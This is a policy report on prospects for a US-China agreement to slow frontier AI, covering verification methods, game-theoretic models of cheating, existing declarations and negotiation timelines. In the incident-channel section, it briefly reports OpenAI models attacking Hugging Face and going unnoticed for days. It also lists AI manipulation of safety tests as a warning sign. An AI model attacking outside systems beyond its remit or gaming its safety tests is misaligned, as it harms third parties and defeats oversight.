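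If governments thought AI was dangerous enough, they would not be tempted to cheat on an agreement. With Gan's other values unchanged, a country would gain nothing by advancing alone if the chance that doing so caused a catastrophe were above 34%, rather than Gan's 20%. Even then, a government that expected its rival to race would race too.

### Why openness can be dangerous

Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, point out that secret cheating can't fully explain why countries rarely agree to limit weapons, because a country can prove its compliance by letting its rival inspect it. With enough monitoring, the rival would detect any cheating at once, and neither country would need to trust the other.

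Inspectors who visit a military base to check for banned weapons may also learn how best to attack it. Coe and Vaynman conclude that monitoring has to reveal enough to deter cheating without giving the monitoring country too large a military advantage. Sometimes no level of monitoring can do both, and then no agreement is possible.

They find this problem in three periods that together account for almost 40% of the world's arming over the past two centuries. After the Gulf War, Iraq obstructed the most intrusive inspections even though it had nothing to hide, because it believed the United States would use them to help overthrow Saddam Hussein. Between the world wars, Britain resisted inspections that might have exposed its military weaknesses. The most successful limits of that period covered only large warships, which governments could count through espionage. Most Cold War agreements also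 covered only weapons that each superpower could monitor from outside.

AI is harder to monitor from outside than battleships. Satellites can find a large data centre, but the same chips can serve customers or train a banned model. To tell which, inspectors may need to see the code, data and models, which are what each country most fears the other will steal. Some of the chips may also be at secret military sites. *Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) describes how governments face a wider dilemma with any technology that has both civilian and military uses, because they want to limit the military competition without giving up the civilian benefits.

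### Counting chips and checking their work

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) divides verification into two tasks. Inspectors have to confirm that declared chips are being used as their owners say, and that nobody has a large undeclared stock of chips.

Counting chips is the easiest place to start. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, say that inspectors could immediately start visiting data centres, counting the chips and installing cameras to check that none are removed. Few factories make advanced chips, so inspectors could also track new ones from the production line. Smuggled chips are harder to find because there may be no formal record of where they went.

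Counting chips doesn't show what they are computing. Nuclear inspectors can tell fuel for a power station from material for a bomb by measuring how enriched the uranium is. But *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) notes that permitted and banned computations leave no physical traces that would let an inspector tell them apart.

Inspectors could instead require each data centre to account for its chips' time. A site with 10,000 H100s has 7.2 million chip-hours in 30 days. If inspectors confirm what the chips were doing for 95% of that time, 360,000 chip-hours remain unexplained. At 5 × 10^14 useful operations a second per chip, that is enough for about 6.5 × 10^23 operations, so in two months the owner could secretly exceed MIRI's proposed limit of 10^24. To confirm the declared work, inspectors could rerun samples of it, but they would need a computing site secure enough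 for both countries to trust with their secrets, which Scher and Thiergart call a tall order.

A simpler method is to restrict the connections between chips. Scher and Thiergart describe groups of 128 chips with fast links inside the group and very slow links to anything outside. The slow links could carry text to and from users, but not the much larger amount of data that chips exchange when they train a model together. Inspectors would need physical access but wouldn't have to see any code. The method probably requires only small changes to existing equipment.

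Small sites are a weakness of any inspection system. Developers are learning to split a training run between data centres, so a banned model could be trained across several sites with perhaps 5,000 chips each. Baker and colleagues consider only uses of thousands of chips over several months. That scope would suit an agreement to stop at today's frontier, but not a training cap as low as MIRI's, which 1,000 H100s would reach in 23 days.

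### Devices on the network and in the chip

A network tap copies the data passing through a cable. Taps between the chips could show whether a cluster ran only its declared work, though nobody has fully solved how to check this from the data. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a tap on the link between a data centre and the outside world. The inspector would record the time of all traffic and compute a hash of it, a short code that changes if the data change. The owner would later have to show that the declared work matched those codes. This avoids fitting a device to every chip, but it can't reveal an undeclared site.

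Inspectors could also attach sensors, such as power meters, to estimate how much computing took place. But a cheating government would try to make a banned run look like permitted work, and Scher and Thiergart expect power readings to be hard to interpret without at least temporary access to the code.

Some checks could be built into chips. To prove its location, a chip could answer signals from servers around the world. A reply within 10 milliseconds shows that the chip is at most 1,500 kilometres from the server, because no signal travels faster than light. The chip would sign its replies with a secret key, so a government that extracted the key could fake the location. Many current chips have security features that could help log their activity, but these may not withstand an attack by a determined state. China would also have reason to distrust features that an American company designed.

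Another proposal, the flexible hardware-enabled guarantee (FlexHEG), would put a secure processor beside each AI chip. The processor might compare the chip's memory with the declared work, or stop the chip from connecting to others. Its enclosure could destroy the chip if anyone tampered with it. In November 2024, Scher and Thiergart thought engineers could design and test one version in less than two years and fit it to existing chips. Two years later, chip monitoring in general is still at the prototype stage, according to *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026).

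### Informants and spies

A secret project also needs people, and some of them may report it. If each person independently had a 1% chance of doing so in a given year, a project of 200 people would have an 87% chance of being exposed that year, compared with 18% for a project of 20. Whistleblowing will therefore become less useful as AI takes over more of the research and projects need fewer people. Regular interviews with researchers could also uncover cheating, but only if some of them cannot lie convincingly.

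Intelligence agencies can recruit informants, intercept messages and break into computers without the other country's permission. Their findings are harder to use in public because other governments may be unable to check them.

| Method | What it can detect | What it can miss | Status in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip counts | Chips missing from declared sites | Smuggled or hidden chips | Possible now, if governments allow access |
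| Data-centre inspection | Undeclared work on known chips | Training split between small sites | Visits possible now, reliable checks of the work need research |
| Network taps | Traffic that doesn't match declared work | Undeclared sites | In development |
| Hardware features | A chip's location and activity | Chips without the feature, or with a stolen key | Some features exist, none that both countries could trust |
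| Whistleblowers and interviews | Any kind of violation | Small, loyal teams | Possible now |
| Intelligence | Any kind of violation | Well-kept secrets | In use |

Baker and colleagues think six largely independent methods could each eventually give meaningful evidence of compliance. An agreement in the next year or two would have to rely mostly on counting chips and on what people reveal.

### How good does the monitoring have to be?

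Gan models this quantitatively, starting with a joint pause at the Automated Coder milestone, when the United States is six months ahead of China.

1. **Cheating is a gamble.** A country that cheats gets 3.2 if nobody finds out in time. If its rival does find out, both race, and it gets 1.0. Complying gives it 2.5 for certain. Cheating therefore stops paying once the chance of getting caught in time reaches 0.7/2.2, or about 32%.
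2. **The finding has to come in time.** China's response window is the time it would need to catch up with the paused United States, which is 12 months at first. If monitoring uncovers cheating at an average rate of *m* findings a month, the chance of a finding within a window of *w* months is 1 − e^(−*mw*). Reaching 32% requires *m* to be at least 0.383/*w*. With a 12-month window that is 0.032 a month, or one finding every 31 months on average.
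3. **Both countries have to accept the cost.** Monitoring costs each of them 27*m*. Since a joint pause is worth only 1.5 more than a race, neither will pay more than that, so *m* can be at most 1.5/27, or about 0.056.
4. **The window therefore has a minimum length.** Dividing 0.383 by that maximum gives 6.89 months. If the window is any shorter, the monitoring needed to prevent cheating costs more than the pause is worth.

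The 32% chance of detection in the first step is surprisingly low. Three independent methods would together reach 32% if each had only a 12% chance of catching a cheat in time. But 32% only makes cheating unprofitable on average, and a country that cheated would still succeed 68% of the time. A cautious government might want a 90% chance of detection. At the start of the pause, that would cost 5.2, more than three times what either country would pay.

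### Why the response window shrinks

Gan assumes that both countries keep adding chips during the pause, with compute doubling every six months. A secret Chinese project that began two years into the pause would have 16 times as much compute as one that began at the start. By the square-root rule, its own research would run four times as fast. The gap between the paused countries would be the same, but China could close it in about half the time. The time doesn't fall to a quarter because much of China's early progress comes from copying American advances, which extra chips don't speed up in the model.

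| Months into the pause | Response window | Findings needed per month | Value of pausing after monitoring costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.00 months | 0.032 | 1.64 |
| 6 | 10.25 months | 0.037 | 1.49 |
| 12 | 8.61 months | 0.045 | 1.30 |
| 18 | 7.10 months | 0.054 | 1.04 |
| 24 | 5.74 months | 0.067 | 0.70 |

The window reaches the minimum of 6.89 months at month 18.9. From then on, both countries would rather race, which is worth 1.0 to each, than pay for enough monitoring. The result changes a good deal with the assumptions:

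| Change from the main case | Minimum window | Cooperation lasts until |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6.89 months | Month 18.9 |
| China matches American safety research | 5.44 months | Month 25.5 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 3.45 months | Month 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | 13.79 months | It never starts |
| A country needs two months to restart | 8.89 months | Month 10.9 |
| Compute doubles every three months | 6.89 months | Month 10.9 |

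Matched safety research helps because it makes a joint pause safer and so more valuable. If monitoring costs half as much, the model stops applying at month 31.8 because the planned 36-month pause would end before a cheating country could catch up. Cooperation doesn't fail at that point. If monitoring costs twice as much, the minimum window is longer than the 12 months available at the start.

These numbers are illustrative. Gan says the values given to survival and control aren't based on evidence, and the cost of monitoring is equally arbitrary. The more general result is that monitoring must improve during a pause if compute keeps growing.

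### Where the model may be too hopeful or too gloomy

Chinese research is probably stronger than Gan assumes. If it were as fast as China's share of AI chips implies, cooperation would last only about four months, judging by Gan's other cases. How long an agreement between two equally capable countries would hold depends on how large a lead would be decisive. It would hold until month 12.4 if a secret project needed the equivalent of 12 months of full-speed progress to gain a decisive lead, but it could not start if the project needed only six.

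The model also assumes that each government will respond when it catches the other cheating. The National Institute for Public Policy, an American defence think tank, argues that Washington tends to avoid confronting violations and to keep observing agreements its opponents have broken, in order to protect the arms control process (NIPP, 2026). If China expected that, it would see few consequences to getting caught, and even excellent monitoring wouldn't deter it.

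A government might also stay paused because it fears a race. Gan's payoffs assume a 40% chance of catastrophe in a race, but the chance is 80% in his simulation of a full-speed race. If both governments believed the higher figure, the United States would at first prefer to stay paused even if China cheated. After six months of safety research, the risk would look low enough for the United States to credibly threaten to race in response to cheating. Cooperation would then be possible from month 6.1 to month 10.4.

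However, Gan assumes that overtaking the paused country is enough to be decisive. In his simulation, if China cheats from the first day, it gets ahead during the pause, but the United States restarts on schedule and still reaches top-expert-dominating AI first. If only that milestone matters, China has much less reason to cheat.

### Could Plan A's five-year pause hold?

Plan A's pause would last more than three times as long as cooperation does in Gan's main case. The comparison is loose because Plan A pauses at a later milestone, top-expert-dominating AI. Plan A would also put nearly every chip in a data centre that the rival inspects, whereas in Gan's model a cheating country can secretly use its whole growing stock of compute.

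A secret project would then have only hidden chips. If China held all of the 1.5% of the world's chips that the AI Futures Project expects inspectors to miss, it would have about 15% of the compute it has received so far. If this hidden stock never grew, Gan's equations would give China a catch-up time of almost two years, and that time wouldn't shrink as the pause went on. So a five-year pause could pass Gan's test if the inspections worked.

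China could still expel the inspectors and openly use all its chips. The United States would know immediately, but after several years of chip production it might have only weeks to respond. Plan A therefore depends on both inspection and the threat to destroy the new data centres.

### Is the chance to restrain AI closing?

Barnett argues that governments could lose the ability to restrain AI before they decide to restrain it, because running a model takes far fewer chips than training one. Training a frontier model may take 10,000 to 100,000 chips, which inspectors can hope to find, but a few chips can run the finished model. Once somebody has trained a model that can automate AI research, governments would have to control much smaller groups of chips.

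A government couldn't reassure a rival by ordering a company to delete a model, because no known method would prove that every copy was gone. Training leaves many copies on different machines, and the largest open models take up only about a terabyte, which fits on a portable drive.

Barnett sorts the ways of losing control by how easily governments could reverse them. Governments could still change their minds about admitting inspectors or punishing violations. They would have difficulty collecting chips that had spread to many owners, or moving a dispersed chip industry back into a few factories. Better algorithms and released models would be almost impossible to take back. Barnett therefore recommends starting now to track chips, keep their production concentrated and develop ways to monitor them.

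The main weakness of this argument is that it doesn't specify when it would be too late to act. Barnett accepts that nobody knows how many untracked chips would be too many, or which capability would be the point of no return. Without a threshold, the same warning would have applied several years ago and could apply several years from now. Barnett replies that governments might recognise the threshold only after passing it, and that the preparations would cost relatively little. This reply is persuasive for tracking chips, which would also help enforce existing export controls, but weaker for an immediate pause, which Barnett doesn't recommend in this paper.

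Political opportunities for an agreement can also arise even as technical ones disappear. Baker and colleagues note that the Cuban missile crisis and the 9/11 attacks both led to fairly rapid cooperation, and a serious AI accident might do the same. Jane Vaynman's new book on arms control, as summarised in New Books Network's *Enemies in Agreement*, finds that uncertainty caused by domestic change, such as a new leader, can make agreements between adversaries possible. But the next change of American president, in January 2029, may come too late if the faster forecasts are right.

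### Putting pressure on China

*How to Make an AI Deal With China* (Salib and Goldstein, 2026) starts from the premise that China won't accept a deal that keeps it permanently in second place. It proposes that the United States threaten to hold China back so that Beijing prefers a deal in which both countries slow down. American restrictions on the chip trade are an obvious source of such pressure, and easing them would give China something in return.

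In Gan's game, this kind of pressure makes a race less valuable to China. If the value of a race to China fell from 1.0 to 0.7, China would be less tempted to cheat, and cooperation would last until about month 23. But too much pressure could undermine the agreement. If the value fell below 0.6, China would rather stay paused than restart after catching the United States cheating. The United States could then cheat safely, so China would have no reason to sign.

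Thorbecke (2026), in *The Art of (Not) Making an AI Safety Deal With China*, wants safety talks kept entirely separate from the economic contest so that extreme risks don't become leverage. A social media account linked to Chinese state television has already warned that such talks could be another attempt to contain China, and a threat over chips would seem to confirm this.

It is also unclear how much leverage the United States has. A column by a supporter of talks (Townhall, 2026) says that the first official AI dialogue in 2024 failed because the United States had no leverage, but that it has some now. The National Interest's *Washington's Willingness to Sell New Chips Shows China's Growing Strength* (2025) argues that fear of trade disruption was already weakening American chip controls, and that China didn't want the chips on offer. The tighter rules of November 2026 make the threat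 of chip controls more believable than it was in 2025. But China can threaten American trade too, and a president who has relaxed chip controls for a share of the revenue may give them up in exchange for something other than a slowdown.

### A pact designed for distrust

In *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*, Wagman (2026) proposes that the two countries agree in advance on warning signs, and on which steps in development would slow or stop if those signs appeared, instead of negotiating a permanent speed limit. The warning signs include a rapid rise in the share of AI research that AI does alone, more sophisticated attempts to manipulate safety tests, and unusual jumps in chip use. Wagman used to run Israel's anti-money-laundering authority and chaired the risk group of the Financial Action Task Force, an international body that fights financial crime.

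Wagman wants the chance of detecting cheating to be high enough, and the consequences of being caught severe enough, that each country complies out of self-interest. She doesn't expect perfect verification. Gan's model has the same condition for compliance.

Wagman's warning signs would be hard to check. An inspector can count chips, but only someone with deep access to a company can judge how much of its research is done by AI. She accepts that evaluators inside American companies wouldn't reassure Beijing. The first sign on her list has arguably appeared already, given METR's findings at Anthropic, so the two countries might have to start by agreeing on a slower pace after all.

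The main objection is that China would sign and then cheat. NIPP (2026) argued in July that Beijing wants AI arms control because American companies would mostly obey a treaty, since courts enforce the law, while the Communist Party would make sure that Chinese companies didn't. The paper compares this with German rearmament under the Treaty of Versailles and Soviet conduct under nuclear agreements. The Soviet biological weapons programme is a similar case, though the treaty it violated had no inspectors.

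NIPP offers this as a description of Chinese intentions, which outsiders can't observe. A well-designed agreement would assume it was true, since Gan's calculation already treats both countries as willing to cheat whenever they would gain from it. But Gan gives both the same chance of getting caught, which is doubtful. An engineer in California who learned of a secret project could go to a reporter or a court, while one in China would risk prison for doing the same. Whistleblowers would therefore expose American cheating more readily than Chinese cheating, and the United States would have to rely more on the technical methods that aren't ready yet.

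## What have the great powers agreed to, and does it affect the pace?

No agreement now in force between governments limits how much compute companies use to develop frontier AI or how fast they develop it. The United States and China have agreed to talk about AI risks, to warn each other of serious incidents and to keep people involved in military decisions. Those promises might help prevent a war, but they don't require any AI company to slow down.

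### Declarations and one treaty

In November 2023, the EU and 28 countries, including the United States and China, signed the first summit declaration on AI safety at Bletchley Park in Britain. They acknowledged that the most capable models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm" and promised to cooperate on identifying the risks. Each country remained free to choose its own policies.

Governments came closer to discussing limits in Seoul in May 2024. Twenty-seven countries and the EU, but not China, said they would work towards defining thresholds at which a model's risks would be intolerable without safeguards. Sixteen companies, including China's Zhipu (now Z.ai), promised to set such thresholds and not to develop or deploy a model if they couldn't keep its risks below those thresholds. A company that kept this promise might have to abandon a training run, but each company chooses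 its own thresholds and tests.

Governments never turned the thresholds into an international rule. In Paris in February 2025, about 60 countries, including China, signed a statement on inclusive and sustainable AI that contained no thresholds. The United States and Britain refused to sign it. A year later in New Delhi, the United States and China both endorsed a declaration, but it was mainly about sharing the benefits of AI.

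In November 2024, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". Their statement covers only one use of AI and does not limit how capable a model may become.

The only binding treaty comes from the Council of Europe, a human rights organisation with 46 member states, which opened it for signature in September 2024. Countries that ratify it must make sure that the use of AI respects human rights, democracy and the rule of law, and must consider whether to ban or suspend particular uses. But national defence is exempt, and so is research on systems that aren't yet available for use, unless testing them could interfere with human rights. The research exemption covers nearly all the work that determines how fast frontier AI advances. The United States signed the treaty under the Biden administration, but China has not signed it.

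In August 2025, the UN General Assembly decided to create a panel of 40 scientists and a yearly Global Dialogue on AI Governance. It planned the first two dialogues for Geneva in 2026 and New York in 2027. The panel summarises evidence without recommending policies, and neither body deals with military AI.

In July 2026, China formed AI partnerships with 28 nations, mainly in the Global South, according to Asia Times (2026). Partnerships like these seem more likely to spread AI than to slow its development.

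### The Super Intelligence Dialogue

American and Chinese officials first held formal talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024, but there was no second round under Biden. *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026) reports that the two countries agreed at a summit in Beijing in May 2026 to resume the talks. Former American officials told Chow that such talks could help the US government learn about China's advances and vulnerabilities, so a government may want them even if it doesn't want to slow AI development.

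The first session of the US-China dialogue on AI took place in September, during trade talks in the United States, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI, to maintain close communication* (2026). China's Commerce Ministry said that US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Chinese Vice-Premier He Lifeng led it.

Xi visited Washington later that month. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) on the visit announced a "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue". "Super intelligence" is President Trump's preferred name for all AI, so the talks are not specifically about AI far beyond human ability. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) gives both governments' wording, which contains two commitments:

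- The countries will "exchange views on risks and benefits" of AI. The White House promised the next exchange "by November 2026", and the Chinese State Council promised it "in November 2026".
- They will set up "a bilateral communication channel" for AI incidents.

Xinhua, China's state news agency, announced the same two points in *Urgent* (2026). The governments also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026). But Kelly, Mishra and Murphy write in *Before the first AI crisis* (2026) that the summit ended without a formal AI agreement.

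Some people have compared the incident channel to the Cold War's "red telephone." It isn't clear which incidents would be serious enough to report, or what each country would tell the other (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026). In mid-November the governments still hadn't said publicly who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert (EconoTimes, *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear*, 2026).

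The channel also depends on someone noticing the incident. When OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face in July, they were loose for several days before the company realised. If they had attacked a Chinese company instead, the US government would have had nothing to report during those days.

### What happened in November

On 10 November, Bessent said Trump and Xi's next meeting, in Shenzhen, would advance the dialogue. He expected the two countries to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

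After the presidents met on 19 November, Bessent said they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions made with AI, and that AI shouldn't act autonomously in "major military actions". He called this one of the main achievements of the trip (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). The agreement goes further than the 2024 statement, which covered only nuclear weapons. But according to *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026), neither government has explained how it would work.

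The Chinese account of the meeting, *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (Xiong, 2026), is vaguer and doesn't include the military pledge. According to this account, Xi called for more communication and coordination on AI's security risks and for AI to remain under human control, and Trump named AI as an area for more cooperation, alongside energy and farm products.

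BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reported that the two men had also agreed to "minimum guardrails" for AI safety. Neither Bessent's description nor the Chinese account lists any, so the phrase may refer only to the promises about human control.

The presidents discussed AI in Shenzhen, but it is unclear whether that counted as the November round of the dialogue. Neither Bessent's remarks nor the Chinese account mentions a separate session for officials, an exchange of testing methods or a working incident channel.

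| Agreement | United States | China | What the governments promised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Declaration, 2023 | Signed | Signed | To cooperate on identifying risks |
| Seoul ministerial statement, 2024 | Signed | Did not sign | To work towards risk thresholds |
| Council of Europe treaty, 2024 | Signed | Did not sign | To protect human rights when AI is used |
| Biden-Xi statement, 2024 | Agreed | Agreed | To keep nuclear decisions under human control |
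| Paris statement, 2025 | Refused | Signed | To make AI inclusive and sustainable |
| UN panel and dialogue, 2025 | Takes part as a UN member | Takes part as a UN member | To study and discuss AI |
| New Delhi declaration, 2026 | Endorsed | Endorsed | To share the benefits of AI |
| Super Intelligence Dialogue, 2026 | Agreed | Agreed | To exchange views and report incidents |
| Shenzhen understanding, 2026 | Announced by Bessent | Confirmed only in general terms | To keep humans involved in military decisions |

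None of these limits compute, research or the pace of development. The White House Accord doesn't either, and it isn't an agreement between states.

### Where the two governments stand on slowing down

The American and Chinese governments have both publicly rejected a slowdown. On 14 September, two days after Amodei called for one, Trump wrote that the only guardrail the country needed was "a STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT" and added, "Whoever wins AI, wins!" The same day, Guo Jiakun, a spokesman for China's foreign ministry, called the American debate "fear-mongering" that would hamper global governance of AI. Forlini (2026), in *Trump, Xi are unlikely to agree to AI slowdown at meeting*, reports both statements.

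The two governments have different reasons. Trump has said he is reluctant to add guardrails because he wants to preserve American leadership, according to The Straits Times. Bessent has argued that a technological lead is the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks. In September 2025, Trump's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, told the UN Security Council that the United States rejected attempts by international bodies to govern AI centrally.

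Many people in China see the calls for a slowdown as an American attempt to stay ahead. George Chen of the Asia Group, a consultancy, told Forlini that Xi regards AI as a once-in-a-lifetime chance to change the balance of technological power. Asia Times reported that Chinese state media and commentators claimed Washington wanted AI on the September agenda because it feared losing the race. The American chip rule of 16 November, three days before the Shenzhen meeting, probably strengthened this suspicion. CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) quotes analysts who expect the new rules to test the fragile détente between the two countries.

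But China hasn't rejected talks about safety. In late September, a government spokesperson said China was willing to continue exchanges through the new dialogue (Beijing Review, *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue*, 2026). Paul Triolo, who advises companies on technology policy, thinks Xi wants "serious dialogue on frontier AI model safety".

These are public statements, and each government might accept something different in a negotiation. A government that hoped to trade a slowdown for tariff cuts or chips would have a reason to look uninterested. Still, Trump and Xi have met three times this year, and no proposal to limit the pace of AI development appears in any public account of those meetings.

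### Amodei's ladder

Global coordination is the third step of Amodei's plan. He describes a ladder of possible agreements with China, from bans on narrow dangerous uses, through shared testing and a speed limit on AI that improves itself, to a full pause. The higher rungs would delay AI more, but compliance with them isn't always harder to verify.

**Bans on narrow uses.** As a bare minimum, Amodei wants both countries to promise not to use AI to develop biological weapons. This should be easy to agree on, since the Biological Weapons Convention already binds both. Compliance would be very hard to verify, as the secret Soviet programme showed. The ban would cause close to zero delay because it restricts how people use a model, and screening customers' requests takes developers very little time. The Shenzhen understanding on military decisions also belongs in this category.

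**Shared testing.** Bessent's proposed exchange of testing methods would be a small start. It needn't expose a company's secrets, because a government can explain how it tests for a danger without handing over any model. Joint standards would be harder. Triolo says the two countries haven't yet reached basic agreement on the role of government, or on which models to test and how.

Shared testing would cause almost no delay unless the countries agreed that a model had to pass the tests before its developer could use it internally.

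How much an agreement would delay AI depends on what it limits. If both countries adopted the 60- to 90-day wait that Amodei wants for American companies, it would delay AI by only about three months.

A limit on measured progress could slow AI development much more. If regulators held both countries to half the normal pace throughout, an 18-month takeoff would last 36 months. Extra chips wouldn't shorten it, because the regulators would tighten other restrictions as compute grew. But they would need a better measure of progress than pretraining loss, and both governments would have to accept it. Inspectors would also have to apply it to unreleased models, so Chinese inspectors might have to work inside Anthropic and American inspectors inside DeepSeek.

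**A full pause** is probably the hardest option politically, since both governments have rejected far milder measures. It would be easier to check than a speed limit, because inspectors would only have to establish whether frontier development was happening, not how fast.

In Gan's main case, a joint pause lasts about 19 months. If the pause starts at takeoff and both countries keep adding chips, it delays top-expert-dominating AI by only about 9 months because of the compute overhang. If they also stopped adding chips, the delay would be the full 19 months.

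| Rung | Progress by December 2026 | Main difficulty | Delay to top-expert-dominating AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bans on narrow uses | A general understanding on military decisions | Catching secret violations | Almost none |
| Shared testing | Bessent expected an exchange of methods | Agreeing which models to test | Almost none, or weeks per model if companies have to wait |
| Speed limit | Both governments dismissed the idea | Measuring progress inside companies | About 3 months for a 60 to 90-day wait, 18 months if the pace is halved |
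| Full pause | Both governments dismissed the idea | Political will, then hidden chips | 9 to 19 months for a 19-month pause |

The two lower rungs could still affect the pace indirectly, because officials who had compared tests for several years would find it easier to agree on a measure of progress. But if the Automated Coder is only a year or two away, there may not be time to climb the rungs one by one.

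### How long would an agreement take?

In 2023, Oliver Guest, a researcher in AI governance, estimated how long it would take the United States and China to agree to ban training runs likely to produce powerful, misaligned AI. The agreement would include inspections, as well as monitoring built into chips.

Guest's forecast begins when political elites become so concerned about extreme risks that very costly measures are possible. He gave a 40% chance that the United States and China would then negotiate seriously, provided that the public was also alarmed and advocates pushed hard for an agreement. This combines a 60% chance that the United States and its allies would agree on what they wanted with a 70% chance that talks with China would follow. He estimated that serious negotiations would take about four years to produce a signed agreement, with a 90% range of two to eight years. He based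 this estimate on five sets of comparable cases, then shortened it because he expected frightened governments to negotiate faster.

The history of arms control gives similar numbers:

| Agreement | Talks began | Signed | Time to signature | Further time to take effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Partial Test Ban Treaty | October 1958 | August 1963 | 4.8 years | 2 months |
| SALT I, on strategic missiles | November 1969 | May 1972 | 2.5 years | 4 months |
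| INF Treaty, on shorter-range missiles | November 1981 | December 1987 | 6 years | 6 months |
| Chemical Weapons Convention | 1980 | January 1993 | About 13 years | 4.3 years |
| New START, on strategic weapons | May 2009 | April 2010 | 11 months | 10 months |

The median time to signature is just under five years. This may be too optimistic for AI, because the table includes only talks that succeeded. New START was quick partly because the negotiators could build on an earlier treaty and decades of experience with inspections, whereas there is no earlier treaty on frontier AI.

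Four years would be too long if current forecasts are right. If the political elites of both countries became alarmed this month and began serious talks, they would sign an agreement in December 2030 by Guest's median. None of the AI Futures Project's August medians for the Automated Coder was later than January 2030, and its forecasters have since become more confident that AI will arrive early.

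Guest's range also gives a rough chance of signing before each forecaster's median date. If the possible durations follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, the chance is well under 1% for Kokotajlo's date of November 2027, about 6% for Halstead's of January 2029, and about 27% for Lifland's of January 2030. Those figures assume that serious talks are certain to happen. If the chance of such talks is 40%, the figures for Halstead's and Lifland's dates fall to about 2% and 11%.

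One country's president thinks his own intelligence is the only guardrail it needs, and the other's foreign ministry talks of fear-mongering. Neither sounds ready for very costly measures, so the countdown to an agreement may not have started yet. However, Guest thought that alarm in one country might be enough, because that country could offer the other something in return.

Newer forecasts are more about whether an agreement will happen than how long it would take. The AI Futures Project estimates a 5 to 20% chance of some form of Plan A. Triolo said in September that any kind of agreement was "a long way" off. Another forecaster was more hopeful and gave at least a 40% chance that an agreement could come in time to matter. That forecaster first guessed that negotiations would take one to two years, especially if the governments agreed in principle and settled the details later, but adopted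 Guest's estimate of four years in a follow-up.

A crisis could also shorten the talks. In the summer of 1963, nine months after the Cuban missile crisis, American, British and Soviet negotiators settled the final terms of the test ban in less than two weeks. They had spent years arguing about inspections, and they succeeded by leaving out underground tests, which were the hardest to detect from abroad. A quick agreement on AI might similarly cover only what governments can already check, such as the number of chips in large data centres.

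Governments can move even faster without a treaty. A president can make a political commitment without the two-thirds Senate vote that a treaty requires, though his successor can drop it just as easily. The first session of the Super Intelligence Dialogue came only four months after the agreement in Beijing, but it required governments only to talk. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami, where AsiaOne expects them to address unresolved tariff issues.
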